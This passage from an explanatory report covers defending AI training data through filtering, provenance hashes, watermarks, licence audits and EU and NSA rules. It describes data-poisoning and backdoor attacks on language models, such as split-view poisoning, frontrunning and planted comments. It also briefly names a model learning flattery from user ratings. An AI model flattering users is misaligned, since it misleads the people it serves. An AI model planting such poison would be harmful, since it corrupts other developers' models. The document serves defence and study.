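The same tools can be used for censorship. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) points out that filtering can suppress whatever its operator considers unwanted, and that anyone who filters public data can influence other developers' models without those developers knowing.

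### When the aims conflict

Filtering worked for dangerous biological knowledge, but a model pretrained on 4chan posts was easier to make polite than one with clean pretraining. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because specialist knowledge comes from a small number of documents, so a model trained without them does not learn it, while rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests requires no rare facts and can be learned from almost any text. They also tested filtered models from Maini and colleagues' project, which did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. For improving a model's conduct, explaining the harm or adding good examples seems more promising than deletion alone.

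A security filter can also affect how well a model learns to refuse. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their models to refuse medical questions and answer everything else. The model trained without medical documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing other requests notably more often.

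They think this model had learned to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. If so, it can recognise a subject it knows nothing about but can't tell apart the fields within it. Filtered models were indeed poor at telling neurology from infectious disease, so a developer would struggle to make them refuse questions about one field but not the other. Recognising a subject by its unfamiliar words would also fail for abuse, which mostly uses everyday words.

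Filtering data to make models more capable may even undermine security. A quality classifier that favours clear explanations will presumably favour clear explanations of dangerous things. If large enough models need no quality filter, as Mohri and colleagues expect, training them on raw text would put hazardous biology back in their training data.

A security filter also withholds knowledge from people with good reasons to use it, such as vaccine researchers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to avoid this by training a model with removable parts, each of which learns one field, such as virology or cybersecurity. Without a given part, the model performed much like one never trained on that field, so a developer could give the full version only to trusted users. One training run replaced five separate filtered ones. The method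 still requires labels for the sensitive text, but it removed knowledge far better than filtering did when the labels were incomplete.

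## Tracking where training data comes from

Filters check a document's text, so they can miss false claims that are well written. Developers can also use a provenance record to check where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it. The record typically lists the web address, the download date, the author or publisher if known, the licence, and each later change with the name of whoever made it.

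### One page, from collection to removal

The news article from earlier has a false claim about a medicine in its comments. When a crawler downloads the page, software records the address and time.

The software then calculates a hash, a short number that depends on every character in the file. Changing "50 mg" to "60 mg" produces a completely different number. With the widely used SHA-256 method, the chance that an altered file has the same hash is about 1 in 10⁷⁷. Anyone who recalculates the hash later and gets the same result can be confident that the file is unchanged.

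An intruder could replace both the file and its hash, so the developer signs the hash with a private key that only it holds. Other people can check the signature with a matching public key. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends keeping such entries in an append-only database, where people can add entries but not alter old ones. One way to build this is to calculate each entry from the one before:

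eₙ = H(eₙ₋₁, dₙ, aₙ)

Here H is the hash function, dₙ is the document's hash, and aₙ records who did what and when. Changing an old entry would change all the later ones, so anyone who had kept a copy of the latest entry would notice.

When the developer strips out the page's menus, the cleaned text gets its own entry and hash, and the person who made the change signs it. Software checks the database again before training. The agencies advise stopping the run and looking for the alteration if the check fails.

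Suppose a reader reports a false comment on a web page months after a developer collected the page as training data. The developer deletes the text but can keep a record of its hash and the reason for removing it. If the record also lists the training runs that used the page, the developer knows which models may need testing or retraining.

All the hashes and signatures were valid even though the training data contained the false comment. They proved that the developer had trained on the page as the crawler found it, with the comment already there.

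### Attacks that a hash can stop

Some large image datasets contain only web addresses and captions, so each developer has to download the pictures. If a site's owner lets its domain name expire, somebody else can buy it and put up different pictures. In this attack, called split-view poisoning, the developer downloads something different from what the dataset's curator saw. The NSA puts the cost of buying enough domains at roughly $1,000 for many datasets and as little as $60 for one. A curator can prevent the attack by publishing a hash of each picture so that developers can discard any that have changed, but they would also lose pictures that a site had only resized.

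Hashes don't stop frontrunning, in which someone makes a bad edit just before a site such as Wikipedia takes a scheduled snapshot, because the curator then hashes the version that already contains the edit. The agencies suggest copying pages in random order or freezing edits long enough for reviewers to check them.

A raw web crawl has no trusted original to hash, so the agencies recommend looking for consensus, for example by trusting a caption only if it appears with the same picture on many sites. Applied to text, this rule might accept the Pravda network's claims, which the network repeats across many sites, and reject an accurate page in Greenlandic because no other page covers its subject. The agencies advise organisations that can't check crawled data to avoid it for now.

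### Missing and wrong licences

A record is useful only if people fill it in correctly. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, audited 44 popular collections of fine-tuning data, made up of 1,858 datasets. They looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had chosen and compared it with the listings on three websites:

| Result | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
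|---|---|---|---|
| No licence listed | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Listing agreed with the audit | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Listing too permissive | 29% | 27% | 16% |
| Restricted datasets listed as open to commercial use | 58 of 432 | 122 of 432 | 7 of 432 |

The last row is better evidence of wrong labels than the third, which includes restricted datasets with no licence listed. The last row covers datasets that the audit classed as limited to non-commercial or academic use. Contributors often seem to have applied the licence for a project's code to its data. Some of the 432 are debatable because the team counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using the output of OpenAI's models to build competing models.

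A licence doesn't show whether the text is true, but it is one of the easier things to record. If people get it wrong this often, records of who wrote each passage are probably even less accurate.

Mahari and colleagues reduced the share of datasets with no known licence to about 30% and released a tool for searching the corrected records. Licensing practice on the hosting sites still looks poor. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) examined 1,015 datasets labelled with permissive licences, which allow reuse if people pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The licence text was missing from 96.5% of them. Even when a dataset had both the text and the notice, only 28% of the models trained on it kept the notice. Of the applications they checked on GitHub, 74% had both, so programmers include them routinely in ordinary software.

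Records about models are incomplete too. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) found no licence information for 188,976 of about 317,000 models. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) cites a figure of 7.1% for the share of Hugging Face models whose listings name their training data, so if a dataset turns out to be poisoned, the listings will identify only a few of the models trained on it. None of these newer studies repeated the 2023 comparison, so they don't show whether the labels have become more accurate.

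### Content credentials and watermarks

Companies can also label machine-made content when they generate it. Content credentials are signed metadata that travel with a file and record its origin and edits. They follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which Adobe, the BBC, Microsoft and others founded in 2021, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID*.

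OpenAI warns in *Advancing content provenance* that uploads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can all remove or break metadata, but it does not measure how often this happens. It therefore also uses SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind that is part of the image itself. OpenAI's checking service reports metadata and watermarks separately, and a sample result in *Content provenance* has valid credentials but no detectable watermark.

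Credentials attached to a file are of little use for filtering web text, because developers reduce pages to plain text before training. A text watermark can survive this step because it consists of a pattern in the choice of words. In one simple design, a secret key divides the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and the model slightly favours one half. A detector with the key counts the favoured tokens, g, among all T tokens and calculates

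z = (g − T/2) / √(T/4)

Unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 favoured ones. If the marked text contains 130, z is 4.2, and unmarked text would reach that count less than once in 50,000 tries. If an editor then replaces half the words, the expected count falls to about 115, which unmarked text reaches 2% of the time. A developer that removed every page scoring that high would lose 20 million of a billion human-written pages. Short texts are also hard to classify. A marked comment of 40 tokens might contain 26 favoured ones, but about 4% of unmarked comments would contain at least that many.

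EU law has made marking much more common. Since 2 August 2026, companies have had to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, though systems already on the market had until 2 December. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that more than 180 organisations have signed a voluntary code on how to do this. Anthropic signed it and began marking Claude's output worldwide, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code* (Bonk, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI announced watermarks for text and code generated in the EU. Text that ChatGPT generates outside the EU may therefore still reach the web unmarked.

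Experts reject some users' fear that watermarks would make Claude write worse (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*). The bigger limitation is that a missing watermark doesn't show that a person wrote the text (Southern, 2026, *What A Claude Watermark Can & Can't Tell You About Authorship*). The text may have been edited too heavily for a watermark to be detected, or it may come from a model that doesn't add one. A developer also can't check for another company's watermark unless that company provides a detector.

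Even a perfect detector of AI-generated text would not show whether the text is accurate. OpenAI warns that its signals do not guarantee that content is accurate or unedited. A developer that discarded all watermarked text would lose correct explanations and keep false statements written by people.

### Archives from before 2022

Old web crawls offer a simpler way to find human writing. Chatbots had written very little of the web before 2022, and Common Crawl's stored copies show what a page contained when it was crawled. A stored copy is better evidence of a text's age than the date printed on the page, which the page's owner can change. Developers can train on the old copies, and researchers can use them to test detectors, as Visokay and colleagues did. Publishing hashes of the archives now would let people check later that nobody had added newer text.

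These archives contain machine translations, automatically generated spam and human errors. They also become less useful every year. A medicine approved in 2025 does not appear in them, so they contain nothing to contradict a false claim about it. Old text therefore gives the least protection on new subjects, where reliable coverage may also be scarce.

Language changes too, and a detector trained on human writing from 2021 may misjudge new slang or technical terms. Adding recent pages to an archive brings machine text back in. *Claude will now watermark all content generated using its tools* (Uko, 2026) cites a 2025 analysis by the software company Ahrefs that found some machine-written text on about three quarters of new pages. That figure is much higher than the estimates of about a third given earlier, probably because the analysis counts pages with only a little machine text.

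### Separating comments from the page

Most filters score a whole page at once, so Graf and colleagues suggest three ways for developers to use provenance within it.

They could remove comments before training or filter them separately from the main text. This would have caught the false claim about the medicine, whatever the quality of the article above it. On forums, though, removing comments would also discard useful answers, since those are user posts too.

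Developers could also give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in. This does not require them to assess the text itself, but it penalises careful writers on open sites and does nothing about false information that a site's owner publishes.

Dataset builders could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and flag user comments that appear only in the later one. A sudden burst of similar comments under old articles would stand out. This check can't be used on a new website, which has no earlier copy, and it can also flag honest readers who comment on old articles. The NSA cautions that web pages can change by any amount between versions, so the size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is suspicious.

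Graf and colleagues offer these as untested suggestions. They also want websites to require logins, limit how fast people can post, and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. WordPress, a publishing system, runs 85% of the pages where they found comments. If its sites blocked every planted comment, the inclusion probability would fall from 0.13% to about 0.02%, and getting 250 comments into a training set would take around 1.3 million random attempts instead of 190,000. This is a best case because attackers can create accounts.

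### What public rules require

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) lists what developers must include in the EU's compulsory summary. They must name large public datasets, their crawlers and the dates of collection. They must also list the top 10% of the domains they crawled by amount of content, though small companies can give a shorter list. They must state whether they trained on user data, name any models on the market that they used to generate training text, and describe how they removed illegal content. They don't have to give the exact mixture of their data, and they report the amount of text only as one of three ranges, of which the middle one is 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

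In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five public summaries of training content, none from a major developer (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). There are now at least 80, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The European Commission gained the power to enforce the rule requiring these summaries on 2 August 2026 and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that it can also restrict a model's access to the market. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

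The joint guidance from NSA and its partners is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that use AI systems. Besides hashes and signatures, it recommends asking suppliers to certify that their data and models are free of known compromised data. Here is how the two would probably have worked in some of the cases described earlier:

| Case | EU summary | Joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 250 poisoned documents in a public crawl | No, the developer only has to name the crawl | Unlikely, since there is no trusted original |
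| Replaced pictures on expired domains | No | Yes, if the curator published hashes |
| Flattery learned from GPT-4o's user ratings | No, it would reveal only that OpenAI used such data | Only if tests for new feedback covered flattery |
| Pravda articles in training data | Possibly, if the developer crawled the sites itself | Possibly, through checks on sources |
| DuckDuckGo's rabies story | No, it leaves out retrieval | Yes, if the search used only authoritative sources |

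The Pravda network published an average of about 24,000 articles per site in 2024, which could easily put its domains in the top 10%, where a researcher could look for them in each developer's list. But the list covers only the sites a developer crawled itself. If the articles arrived through Common Crawl, the summary would list only Common Crawl, not the Pravda domains. The European Commission also won't check whether a developer used a particular work.

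Some of the agencies' advice is out of date. They recommended adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, Souly and colleagues showed that this doesn't work for the gibberish backdoor, though the advice is still reasonable for false claims about well-covered subjects.

### Who pays for clean data

Suppose that checking a shared dataset costs c and is worth b to each of N developers. They gain as a group if

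N × b > c

but a developer that pays alone gains only if b > c. If checking costs $5 million and is worth $1 million to each of 20 developers, the group would gain $15 million, yet none of them has a reason to pay for it alone. Each would rather wait for somebody else to do it.

Much of the work falls to people who don't sell AI models. Academic organisations helped create 69% of the datasets in the audit by Mahari and colleagues, compared with 21% for industry labs. The NSA and its partners want curators to certify their data but leave the final responsibility with the organisations that use it. Organisations that check the same dataset separately duplicate each other's work, and small ones may not check at all.

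Openness also has drawbacks for developers. Mahari and colleagues note that copyright disputes discourage them from naming their sources. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can see exactly which sources and filters open-data projects such as Olmo use, though nobody has measured how much this helps an attacker. The EU's fines give developers a reason to describe their data, but not to clean it for other people's benefit.

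Sharing the results of checks would take much less effort than sharing the work of checking. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of a million known bad documents would fit in 32 megabytes, and publishing them would not spread the documents. A list of hashes catches only exact copies. Matching near-copies would catch more, but it could also remove articles that quote a false claim to correct it.
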